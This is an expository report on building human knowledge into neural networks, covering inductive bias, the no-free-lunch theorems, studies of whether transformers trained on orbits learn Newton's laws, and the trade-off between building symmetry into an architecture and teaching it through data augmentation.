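# Building human knowledge into neural networks, and the cost of teaching it through training data

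## What it means to constrain a neural network with human knowledge

Informed machine learning means training a model on both a set of examples and knowledge that people had before anyone collected the examples. Von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues proposed the name in *Informed Machine Learning* (2019) as an umbrella term for work that had gone by several others, such as physics-informed deep learning. The knowledge can be a physical law, a logical rule, a set of concepts or a standard of conduct. The usual alternative is to collect examples that reflect the knowledge and rely on the model to learn it from them alone.

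Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Review of Some Techniques for Inclusion of Domain-Knowledge* that the literature has no accepted definition of domain knowledge. In this report, it means what people already know about a task, in a form that someone can check, such as an equation, a rule or a list of concepts. A human model, in this report, is a description of part of the world that people have written down and reason with, such as Newton's laws. In AI safety, the phrase often means an AI system's model of human beings, for instance of what they prefer or would approve, as in Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models*.

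### How a network learns, and what the examples leave open

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve to produce a number for the next layer. The weights and constants are the adjustable numbers, called the network's parameters.

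For example, a network might predict the temperature of a cooling cup of coffee from its starting temperature, the room temperature and the minutes since pouring. Its training examples are thermometer readings. Training also needs a loss, which is a score for how wrong the predictions are. A common choice is the squared difference between the prediction and the reading.

A model with a single parameter is enough to show how training works. Suppose the model is 90 − w × minutes and w is 2, so it predicts 70 °C after ten minutes. The measured temperature is 62.5 °C, so the error is 7.5 degrees and the loss is 56.25. The slope of the loss with respect to w (its gradient) is −150, so raising w lowers the loss. Training moves w a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.001, w becomes 2.15, the prediction falls to 68.5 °C and the loss drops to 36. A real network updates all its parameters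 this way at once, usually using a small random batch of examples for each step, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes.

This loss measures the network's error only at the times when someone took a reading. Suppose the coffee starts at 90 °C in a room at 20 °C, and the thermometer shows 62.5 °C after ten minutes and 45.8 °C after twenty. Newton's law of cooling, by which coffee loses heat in proportion to the gap between its temperature and the room's, fits all three readings and gives 23.5 °C after an hour. A parabola also fits all three, but it falls to about 40 °C at around half an hour and then climbs to 87 °C after an hour. Both curves have a loss of essentially zero. Researchers call it underspecification when many functions fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere.

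### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorem

The choice between the curves has to depend on something other than the data. In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition of a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, 2025). This is now called inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some functions over others that fit the same data.

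The no-free-lunch theorems show that a learner needs some constraint. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and the task is to predict which kinds are tasty. Suppose a learner has the answers for six. The other two kinds allow four combinations of answers. Whatever the learner predicts, it is entirely right under one combination, entirely wrong under another, and half right under the remaining two. If all four are equally likely, every learner's expected accuracy on the unseen kinds is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

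In general, with n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m inputs already observed, exactly k^(n−m) functions fit the observations. At any unobserved input, equal numbers of these functions give each of the k outputs. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example with 19 inputs and 19 outputs. The learner has seen that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, which leaves about 288 quintillion functions. One is f(x) = x, which maps 0 to 0. Another is f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) modulo 19, which maps 0 to 9.

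Ebtekar and colleagues find a family of 361 functions for each of the two candidates, so we cannot choose between them by preferring the smaller family, even though a smaller family has less room to fit the data by accident. Learning the right bias from earlier problems does not help either, because the same count applies to the step from those problems to the next one.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether it is reasonable to assume that all functions are equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming from the start that learning is impossible. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) add evidence that real problems are very unlike random ones. Real datasets compress well, which random ones almost never do, and neural networks tend towards simple functions even on tasks very different from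 those they were designed for. When Goldblum and colleagues reshaped tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images, networks built for photographs still generalised.

The theorem establishes that a learner needs some bias, but not that each problem needs its own expert knowledge. A general preference for simplicity works for many problems, but hard cases remain because what counts as simple depends on the language of description. Among polynomials, the parabola that predicts the coffee will reheat is about as simple as a curve gets, while Newton's law of cooling takes only one short line as a differential equation.

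### Three goals that are easy to confuse

Someone who wants a network to conform to a human model may have any of three goals, and it is easy to mistake success at one for success at another.

The most modest goal is for the network's outputs to obey a rule. For the coffee network, the rule might be that the predicted temperature never falls below the room's and never rises over time. Anyone can test this from the predictions alone. But the requirement is weak, because a network that predicts 90 °C for every minute of the day satisfies it.

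A stronger goal is for the network's internal computation to use the human model. The network would represent the temperature difference between the coffee and the room, and one step of its computation would shrink that difference in proportion to its size. Good predictions do not show that this is happening, since a network could match Newton's curve by interpolating among thousands of similar cups. Satisfying the rules does not show it either, because a network can satisfy a set of logical rules under an interpretation that nobody intended (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025, *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*).

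Most people ultimately want a network to behave correctly in new situations. Suppose every cup in the training data was hot, and someone asks about an iced coffee. That input is out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs in kind from the training data. Iced coffee warms up, so the rule that temperature never rises will make a network that follows it wrong. A network that computes with Newton's law will get it right, because the gap between the coffee's temperature and the room's is now negative, which reverses the direction of change. But a network that uses a human model faithfully will still be wrong wherever the model is wrong. Newton's law in this simple form has no term for a warming plate, for example, so it fails for a hot cup placed on one.

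### Where the knowledge can enter

Von Rueden and colleagues sorted many research papers by where knowledge enters the making of a model. They found four places: the training data, the set of functions the model can represent (for a neural network, mostly its architecture), the learning algorithm (mostly the loss), and the finished model's output. Dash and colleagues use a coarser division into input data, loss and model. Named intermediate concepts belong to the architecture in both schemes, but they have their own entry below because they serve a distinct purpose.

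- **Training data.** Someone uses Newton's law to simulate ten thousand imaginary cups and adds the results to the real readings. A cheaper variant is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of existing examples. If the cup and the room both start five degrees warmer, the whole cooling curve should sit five degrees higher, so each real reading yields further ones at no cost.
- **Architecture.** The designer fixes the form of the output as room temperature plus e^g, where g is whatever the network computes. Since e^g is always positive, no setting of the parameters can produce a prediction below room temperature.
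- **Loss.** The designer adds a penalty for breaking the law.
- **Intermediate concepts.** The network must first produce a number labelled "cooling rate", and a fixed formula turns that number into a temperature. A person can then read the rate and notice, say, that it is implausibly high for a thermos flask. Such a layer of named quantities is a concept bottleneck.
- **Final output.** A separate program checks each prediction and either discards it, marks it as suspicious or raises it to room temperature if it falls below.

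The loss needs a closer look, because it is the entry point where knowledge most resembles extra data. In the form that von Rueden and colleagues give, leaving out a general penalty on complicated functions, training minimises

total loss = λ₁ × (error on the readings) + λ₂ × (violation of the known equation)

where the two λs set how much each part counts. The violation term needs no thermometer readings, only inputs and the network's own predictions. With a cooling constant of 0.05 per minute, Newton's law requires the rate of change of the temperature plus 0.05 times the gap to equal zero. At the one-hour mark the parabola is rising by about 3.2 degrees a minute with a gap of 67 degrees, so the sum comes to about 6.5 instead of zero, and its square, about 43, goes into the loss. Newton's curve adds nothing. The penalty separates the two curves at a moment when nobody measured anything.

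The penalty is a soft constraint, a requirement that training encourages but the network can still violate. If λ₂ is small, or the readings conflict strongly with the law, the trained network will violate the law somewhat. The e^g formula is a hard constraint, which holds for every output because of how the system is built. Raising low predictions to room temperature is also a hard constraint, provided that the program checks every prediction. Extra training data constrain the network even less directly than a penalty, since they act only through the ordinary error term.

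A hard constraint can rule out the correct answer, as the e^g formula does for an iced coffee. A soft constraint can give way when the data contradict the knowledge, which D'Avila Garcez and Odense count among its advantages. Wilson (2025) goes further in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, arguing that hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. In one demonstration, he fits polynomials to three kinds of data. A 15th-degree polynomial with a penalty that grows for the higher powers did as well as or better than both a 2nd-degree polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-degree one at every size of training set. Wilson measures average performance, though, and a soft constraint does not guarantee that every output will stay within a limit, which an engineer may need.

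### An early system, and the argument from cost

The idea is older than modern deep learning. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes KBANN, a system that translates written rules into a starting network and then refines it with ordinary training. For the rule "A holds if B, C and D hold and E does not", the program creates a neuron for A, gives it connections of weight 4 from B, C and D and of weight −4 from E, and sets its threshold at 10. When the rule's conditions hold, the incoming sum is 12 and the neuron switches on; if any condition fails, the sum is at most 8 and it stays off. Towell and Shavlik tested the system on promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede genes. The rules, which a colleague drew from the biological literature, were too strict to recognise any of the 53 promoters in the data. Yet the network built from them needed only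 about 15 training examples to come within five percentage points of the error rate it reached with 80, while an ordinary network needed more than 50 to approach its own best level. On a second DNA task, finding the boundaries of the segments that cells cut out, KBANN led by about 20 points on small training sets but trailed by two points on the largest. Towell and Shavlik give one possible explanation, that the rules kept the network from reaching a better solution far from them. Training can also erase knowledge that exists only in the starting weights, as D'Avila Garcez and Odense observe.

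Towell and Shavlik compare the two sources of knowledge to two ways of teaching a person to recognise a class of objects. A teacher can define the class, or can show many objects and tell the student only which ones belong. They expected a learner with both to need fewer examples, and they noted that even a large collection of examples may contain few or none of the rare exceptions. Extended from DNA to any behaviour that people want from a network, this becomes an argument about cost:

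1. People want correct behaviour in more situations than anyone can list.
2. An example gives the right output for one situation. It bears on other situations only by implication, through the network's inductive bias.
3. Wherever the implication fails, closing the gap takes more examples, and someone has to notice the gap, produce the examples and check them.
4. Therefore, when people already have the knowledge that the examples are meant to convey, stating it directly should be cheaper than teaching it through data.

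## Why accurate predictions do not show that a network uses the human model

The argument from cost assumes that a training example affects what a network does in new situations only through the network's inductive bias. This is easiest to examine where people know the right model exactly, as with planetary orbits. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a law of force, which also covers many kinds of motion that are not elliptical. Both accounts give the same prediction for where a planet will be next, so a network that predicts orbits accurately might be continuing ellipses, computing forces or doing something that nobody has thought of. This is another case of underspecification, and more orbits of the same sort will not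 resolve it, because the rival accounts give the same predictions for all of them.

### The orbit experiment

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on orbits simulated with Newton's laws, then tested whether it had learned Newton's mechanics. The network was a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 109 million parameters. It learned to predict the next token in a sequence, where each token is an entry from a fixed vocabulary. Here the tokens stood for the positions of a star and up to ten planets, recorded every week or every six months. The training set held 20 billion tokens from ten million simulated solar systems.

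On solar systems outside the training set, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the quantities predicted. Compared with a baseline that leaves every planet in place, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as F = G·m₁·m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to output this force by training it further on the true force at 1% of the positions in our solar system. Its predictions of the force at the other positions were poor.

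The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To see what law its answers implied, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. Five random samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one sample, the force came out proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which depends on neither the distance nor the star's mass.

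The task was feasible. Vafa and colleagues ran the same procedure on a very simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities and looked up the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its answers in all five samples. They also tested whether the planets' tiny masses caused the failure by training another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The implied law became m₁/e^r, which is simpler but still wrong.

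### The inductive bias probe

A failure on force might be specific to that quantity, so Vafa and colleagues designed the inductive bias probe, a more general test of how a network extrapolates from very little data.

The probe is easiest to follow in a small artificial world. An agent starts on square 1 of a line of numbered squares, and each move takes it one square right, one square left or nowhere. The true state is the square on which it stands. The sequences "right, stay" and "right, right, left" look different, but both end on square 2, while "right, right" ends on square 3. A network first trains on many such sequences by predicting the next move. The probe then has four steps:

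1. Assign each square a random output, 0 or 1. Every sequence that ends on that square gets its output.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on a small sample of sequences with these outputs.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random outputs. Vafa and colleagues used 100 such datasets of 100 examples each.

Since the outputs are random, the only sound basis for extrapolating them is the square. Two sequences that end on the same square should get the same prediction in every round, and sequences that end on different squares should often get different ones. Two scores measure this:

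R-IB = E[ 1(m_D(x), m_D(x′)) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(m_D(x), m_D(x′)) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

Here x and x′ are two input sequences, φ(x) is the true state at the end of x, and m_D is the network after fine-tuning on dataset D. The function 1(a, b) equals 1 if a and b are equal and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB is how often the network gives the same output for two inputs that end in the same state, and D-IB is how often it gives different outputs for two inputs that end in different states.

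The invented results below cover four datasets, with one mistake, on "right, right, left" in dataset 3.

| Dataset | Outputs assigned to squares 2 and 3 | "Right, stay" (square 2) | "Right, right, left" (square 2) | "Right, right" (square 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two sequences that end on square 2 agree in three of the four datasets, so R-IB is 0.75. They differ from the sequence that ends on square 3 in three of eight comparisons, so D-IB is 0.375. A perfect learner would score 1 on R-IB but only 0.5 on D-IB, because two different squares receive the same random output half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 matches an uninformative model. They need both scores because a network that always outputs 0 has a perfect R-IB even though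 it never distinguishes two states.

The state of an orbit consists of continuous quantities (masses, relative positions and relative velocities), so two orbits almost never have exactly the same state. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared degrees of similarity, using weighted sums of these quantities as the artificial outputs. The fine-tuned transformer should have given two inputs similar outputs whenever a predictor with access to the true state did. Instead, it often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

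### Legal moves without the board

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to the line of squares and to the board game Othello, where the state is the whole 8-by-8 board. All five network designs they tested had learned their original task. The networks' top prediction was a legal move every time on a line of five squares and more than 99% of the time in Othello.

The probe scores were high on very short lines and fell as the number of squares grew. At five squares, the transformer scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. An LSTM, an older design that carries a running memory from one token to the next, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, no better than a transformer without previous training, which scored 0.71 and 0.84.

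Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks track only as much of the board as they need to predict the next move. Many different boards allow the same legal moves, and training a network to predict the next move does little to make it distinguish them. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with the right set of legal moves. In the probe, the transformer also distinguished pairs of boards less well when they had the same legal moves (D-IB of 0.46) than when they had different ones (0.63).

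A network with a low score may still have learned something about the board from its original training. In a separate test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to judge which colour had more tiles. The transformer that had trained on Othello games reached 96% accuracy, against 75% for one with no earlier training. The probe measures which distinctions a network makes by default when it has few examples, and the network may still learn the others from more examples. The probe can also test only for a model that someone has proposed. It gave evidence that the orbit network was not biased towards Newton's mechanics, but did not show what the network was biased towards.

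### Three missing biases

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to three general assumptions missing from the transformer's set-up: nearby points in space are related (spatial smoothness), small errors should not grow (stability), and the immediate past determines what happens next (temporal locality).

Smoothness was missing because of the tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate axis, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun), into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. A coordinate of 1 AU falls into bin 3,570 and one of 1.02 AU into bin 3,571, but the network treats these bin numbers only as labels. Each bin starts with its own random list of 768 numbers, so bin 3,570 is at first no more related to bin 3,571 than to bin 12. The network has to learn from the data which bins are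 neighbours.

Liu and colleagues measured how well the network had learned the bins' positions by looking for a weighted sum of the 768 numbers representing each bin that gives its true coordinate. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, the best such sum had an R² of about 0.86. When the estimated coordinates are plotted, a circular orbit breaks up into four fuzzy clouds of points. Calculating a gravitational force requires the distance r, and a network without accurate coordinates has no reliable way to get it.

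To find out what a good map takes, they trained small transformers on a simpler problem, the prediction of one-dimensional sine waves. They varied the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V, and fitted a formula to the map's shortfall from perfection:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to produce a map of the same quality. However, the formula cannot be extrapolated to the orbit network. For 20 billion tokens and 7,000 bins, it predicts a shortfall of about one ten-millionth, but the measured shortfall is 0.14. Liu and colleagues themselves found that the benefit of extra data slowed markedly with 7,000 bins, while cutting the number of bins to 128 improved the map dramatically.

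A network can also take coordinates as ordinary numbers, without bins, which preserves the map from the start. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. A network forecasts an orbit by feeding its own predictions back in, so small errors accumulate until the simulated planet falls into the sun or flies away. Bins limit this buildup by restricting every prediction to a finite set of positions. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training and kept the true next position as the target, so the network learned to correct slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, networks using ordinary numbers outperformed those using bins at every training set size.

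Even so, Newton's law appeared only after a further change, to the context length, which is the number of past positions available to the network. Newton's mechanics needs very few. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the third bends the path towards the star. For a star of known mass, the acceleration depends only on the planet's current position. A network that continues an ellipse by geometry alone needs enough earlier points to determine the ellipse's size, shape and orientation.

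Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and examined each with linear probes. For each quantity of interest, they found the weighted sum of the network's internal values that best matched it and recorded the R² of the fit.

| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Parameters of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

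With a long context, the network represented the ellipse almost perfectly and the force only roughly. A short context reversed this, and intermediate lengths gave intermediate results. The long-context network also made better predictions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. Choosing between the two networks by predictive accuracy would therefore have favored the one that represented Newton's law less accurately.

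### How much the researchers had to know

None of the three biases specifies mass, gravity or an inverse-square law. Earlier successes relied on more built-in knowledge. Vafa and colleagues cite work by Lemos and colleagues, whose network recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data but had Newton's laws of motion built into its architecture. Restricting a network to recent positions builds in much less, yet it achieved what training on 20 billion tokens had not.

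But Liu and colleagues already knew which model they wanted the network to learn. They tried a context of two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs only two, whereas a search guided by prediction error would have led them to longer contexts. They checked for success by probing the network for force, which, as they acknowledge, requires knowing in advance what to look for.

Their orbits were also simpler because all of them had the same strength of gravity, so the force was a fixed function of the planet's position. In the simulations of Vafa and colleagues, the star's mass ranged from half to five times the sun's, and the network had to infer it from the motion. Two positions give a velocity but no acceleration, so they do not determine the star's mass. A context of two positions would therefore have been too short for the original problem, and choosing the right length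 there requires still more knowledge of the physics.

Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, questions whether a good model of the world has to use Newton's laws. People predict the flight of a ball without solving equations of motion, and many models may do equally well on a single task. For those who want a network to learn Newton's laws, Liu proposes limiting part of it to the recent past. Limiting the whole network would hurt tasks, such as video generation, that depend on much earlier events. Liu also proposes training on more varied tasks. Ellipses don't help predict chaotic motion, for example, while Newton's laws still apply. This would solve the problem through data, but only if someone picks tasks on which the rival models make different predictions.

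### Whether fine-tuning destroyed the physics

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) give the most direct reply to Vafa and colleagues in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They repeated the orbit experiment and argue that the network had encoded the physics until the fine-tuning used in the test overwrote it. They left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe for force to its internal values. On 50 test sets outside the training distribution, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force and an average error of 24.5%. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05 and the error was 81.5%.

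Internò and colleagues also found that the parts of the network that fine-tuning had altered most became less correlated with the planet's speed and distance, but not with mass. They attribute this to narrow data, because every star in their copy of the fine-tuning set had the mass of the sun. This explanation fits the test on our own solar system, but it fits the five strange formulas less well, since Vafa and colleagues say the data behind those included stars of many masses.

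Fine-tuning is an unreliable way to measure what a network had already learned. In a simulation of exploding stars, none of the networks that Internò and colleagues tested predicted the explosion well, and linear probes found almost no trace of the relevant physics. Full fine-tuning still produced a correlation of 0.71, because the network learned the new task from the fine-tuning data.

It is less clear whether the orbit network used Newton's law before fine-tuning. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, and Liu and colleagues could read force with an R² of about 0.9 from a network that mainly represented ellipses. Force depends on position, so any network that represents positions fairly well will contain something that resembles force. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from their probe includes a 1/r² term but adds another expression to it, whereas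 Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by the masses. Their evidence shows that the network contained approximate information about force. Vafa and colleagues asked whether the network relies on such information in a new task, which is how people would normally use such a network.

### Later and larger tests

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, added physical knowledge to a transformer of about the same size, again with 7,000 bins. They trained some versions to also output the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, this reduced the average squared error of the forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14 AU², and the error fell in every run.

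Better forecasts did not reliably come with better physics. Adding a component that calculates with the relative positions and motions of the bodies gave the most accurate standard forecasts, but the angular momentum of the predicted orbits drifted more than without it. Christou and colleagues fine-tuned nine versions of the network on a few force labels per orbit, then compared the directions of the predicted and true forces. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the plain version scored 0.34. The highest score was 0.54, from a version that was not the most accurate forecaster. These force results come from a single training run of each version.

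Making a network larger does not seem to be enough to make it use the human model, though the evidence on large models is less direct. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor. However, the test covered only five solar systems, the prompt did not mention that the values were forces, and newer models have since replaced all three. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, tested five designs of network for forecasting physical systems, each in several sizes. How well a network generalised depended on the physical regime, the time scale and the starting conditions, and neither scale nor prior training reliably removed these weaknesses. Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues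 (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?*, used data from 316 physical equations to test four large models that fill in missing entries in tables. The models predicted better than six other methods but showed no sign of using the units of measurement, which a physicist would use to rule out most formulas.

Removing parts of a system gives more direct evidence about what it uses. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied agents that learn an internal simulation of their surroundings and are supposed to plan with it. One agent, TD-MPC2, learned from images to swing up a pendulum and balance a pole on a cart. It earned high rewards even though its simulation was inaccurate. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then removed the components that estimate rewards and choose actions directly, so the agent had to plan with the simulation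 alone. Its performance dropped sharply, which showed that those components had been compensating for the faulty simulation.

Some evidence points the other way. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) examines video models trained on swinging pendulums, with no physical law in the loss. One term in the law of the pendulum matters mainly for wide swings and accounts for only 0.74% of the squared displacement in the training clips. Most of that comes from the 1% of clips with swings beyond 45 degrees. Five of the models still reproduced the term's effect when given two seconds of earlier video. Without that video, only some did.

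## Building a known symmetry into the architecture

Rotating a whole solar system by 90 degrees around its star rotates every force with the planets without changing its strength. Physicists know this symmetry exactly and can state it in one line. A designer can build it into a network, or use a short program to generate any number of correct new training examples by rotating existing ones. Both methods give the network the same knowledge, so researchers can compare the resources each requires more exactly than they can for most human knowledge.

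### Invariance and equivariance

A symmetry of a task is a transformation of the input that either leaves the right answer unchanged or changes it in a known way. A set of such transformations is called a group if it includes doing nothing, a way to undo each member, and the result of applying any two members in turn. The rotations of an image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group of size four, and the rotations of an object in space form an infinite group.

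Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, define a network f as equivariant if

f(ρ_X(g) x) = ρ_Y(g) f(x)

for every input x and every member g of the group. Here ρ_X(g) is what g does to an input and ρ_Y(g) is what it does to an output. In words, transforming the input transforms the output in the matching way. Invariance is the special case in which the output does not change:

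f(ρ_X(g) x) = f(x)

Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, so a network that predicts energy should be invariant to rotation. The forces on its atoms rotate with the molecule, so a network that predicts forces should be equivariant.

Averaging makes any network invariant to a finite group G with |G| members:

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) × Σ f(ρ_X(g) x), summed over every g in G

Suppose a network estimates the probability that a microscope image shows a cancer cell, and gives 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5 for the four quarter-turns of one image. The average is 0.7. If the image is first turned by 90 degrees, the network processes the same four pictures in a different order, and the average is still 0.7. The two averages match for any parameter values, even before training, so averaging imposes a hard constraint. When a network predicts forces, the program turns each predicted arrow back before averaging,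 which makes the result equivariant.

Averaging over four rotations takes four times the computing, and nobody can average exactly over infinitely many, so designers usually make each layer equivariant instead. Convolution, the standard operation in image networks, applies the same small filter at every position, so shifting a photograph shifts the layer's output by the same amount. Many molecular networks use tensor products, which are slow but combine directional quantities only in ways that rotate correctly with the molecule.

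*Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2025) describes a faster method. The network gives each atom its own set of axes, which turn with the molecule, and describes the atom's surroundings along those axes. The description is the same whichever way the molecule faces, so ordinary layers can process it. These networks trained four to five times as fast as Equiformer, a widely used tensor-product network, but their errors were larger on all four properties in the comparison.

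### Teaching the symmetry through data

Data augmentation leaves the network as it is and replaces the training set with

{ (ρ_X(g) x, ρ_Y(g) y) for every g in G and every original example (x, y) }

Symmetries are the most favourable case for teaching through data, because a program can generate the missing examples with correct labels. Adding copies of each image rotated by one, two and three quarter-turns expands 1,000 labelled images to 4,000, and nobody has to label the other 3,000. The argument that teaching through data takes a lot of human work is therefore weaker here, since it assumes that people must notice each gap in the examples, fill it and check the result.

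Augmentation does not guarantee that the trained network will be symmetric. Gerken and Kessel point out that training still searches among all the functions the network can represent, including asymmetric ones. They expect the result to be only approximately symmetric, and only for inputs like those in the training data. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports a test in which augmentation covered the whole group. The ordinary network caught up on the task but never became exactly symmetric.

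Gerken and Kessel prove that the average prediction of many networks can be equivariant even when the individual networks are not. The networks are very wide, start from different random parameters, and train on a fully augmented set. In the limit of infinite width and infinitely many networks, the average is exactly equivariant at every stage of training, even on inputs unlike the training data. A finite collection only approximates this result, and each network in it needs its own training run. In *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Dong, Flinth and Gerken (2026) need only one run because they train a probability distribution over the parameters. Under certain conditions, a distribution that starts out symmetric stays symmetric throughout training on augmented data.

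### How many examples a symmetry is worth

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, prove that building in invariance to a finite group effectively multiplies the number of examples by the size of the group. For the four quarter-turns, 1,000 labelled images could then be as useful as 4,000. For an infinite group such as the rotations in space, the gain comes mainly from reducing the number of dimensions in which the learner has to generalise.

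Building in the quarter-turns can multiply the effective number of examples by at most four. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) expresses this effective number as n/ν, where n is the actual number of examples and ν is at most 1. As n grows, ν falls towards 1/|G|, which is 0.25 here. If ν were still 0.4 at 1,000 images, the effective number would be 2,500. Both theorems concern kernel methods, which predict from an input's similarity to the training examples, so they do not automatically apply to neural networks.

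Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested the prediction on small neural networks. The inputs were points in a flat ring, labeled positive if they fell inside one of the n petals of a flower and negative if they fell in the gaps. Turning the flower by one nth of a circle leaves it unchanged, so the group has n members. All the networks had 1,185 parameters. One averaged its output over the n correct turns, one averaged over n turns by the wrong angle, and one had no constraint. Adly looked for the smallest training set with which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy.

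| Petals | Correct symmetry | No constraint | Wrong symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 800 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 800 |
| 6 | 100 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 12 | 400 | 6,400 | not reached with 6,400 |

With four petals, building in the correct symmetry reduced the training data needed by a factor of four, as predicted. The true requirement may have been lower, because 50 examples was the smallest training set tested. With twelve petals, the reduction was a factor of sixteen.

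Adly summarises the results as an exchange rate between symmetry and data, the slope of log₂(saving) against log₂(n), where the saving is the number of examples needed without the symmetry divided by the number needed with it. The theory predicts a slope of 1, so that doubling the size of the group doubles the saving. The estimate was 1.28, with a 95% interval from 0.92 to 2.05, but this interval ignores the variation between training runs. An interval from a smaller replication that includes this variation runs from −0.63 to 1.72, so the data do not rule out a saving that stays the same or shrinks as the group grows. The training sets doubled in size at each step, which forced every measured saving to be a power of two. A rerun with finer steps gave a slope of −0.82 and an interval from −4.82 to 1.71, which is too wide to show whether the saving grows with the group. Adly chose this measure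 after seeing the first results, and describes the study as exploratory.

The harm from a wrong symmetry is easiest to see with four petals. The correct turns are multiples of 90 degrees, but the wrong ones were multiples of 63, so a point in the middle of a petal was averaged with one point in another petal and two in the gaps. With three to eight petals, a network with the wrong symmetry needed at least four times as many examples as one with no constraint, and with twelve it never reached 80% accuracy. The statistical support is weaker than the table suggests, because Adly's interval for the wrong symmetry against no constraint includes zero, although the interval against the correct symmetry shows a clear difference.

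If a hard constraint in the architecture contradicts the task, more data cannot correct the resulting errors. For example, a network invariant to half-turns will never distinguish a 6 from a 9. Augmenting the training data with half-turns would also cause errors, because it would label upside-down 6s, which look like 9s, as 6s.

Adly also compared the network constrained to the correct symmetry with an augmented one. In the main experiment, the augmented network never reached 80% accuracy with three or more petals. But the augmentation was unusual, because training scored only the average of the network's outputs over the n turns. No single output had to be right, yet the test used a single output. When Adly averaged the outputs in the test as well, the augmented network performed the same calculation as the constrained one and matched its accuracy exactly after each pass through the data.

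### Savings in data and savings in computing

A network that needs fewer examples does not necessarily need less computation. Adly's constrained network processed n copies of each point, so if it needed 1/n as many examples, the total computation was about the same. In that case, the symmetry helped only where data were scarce.

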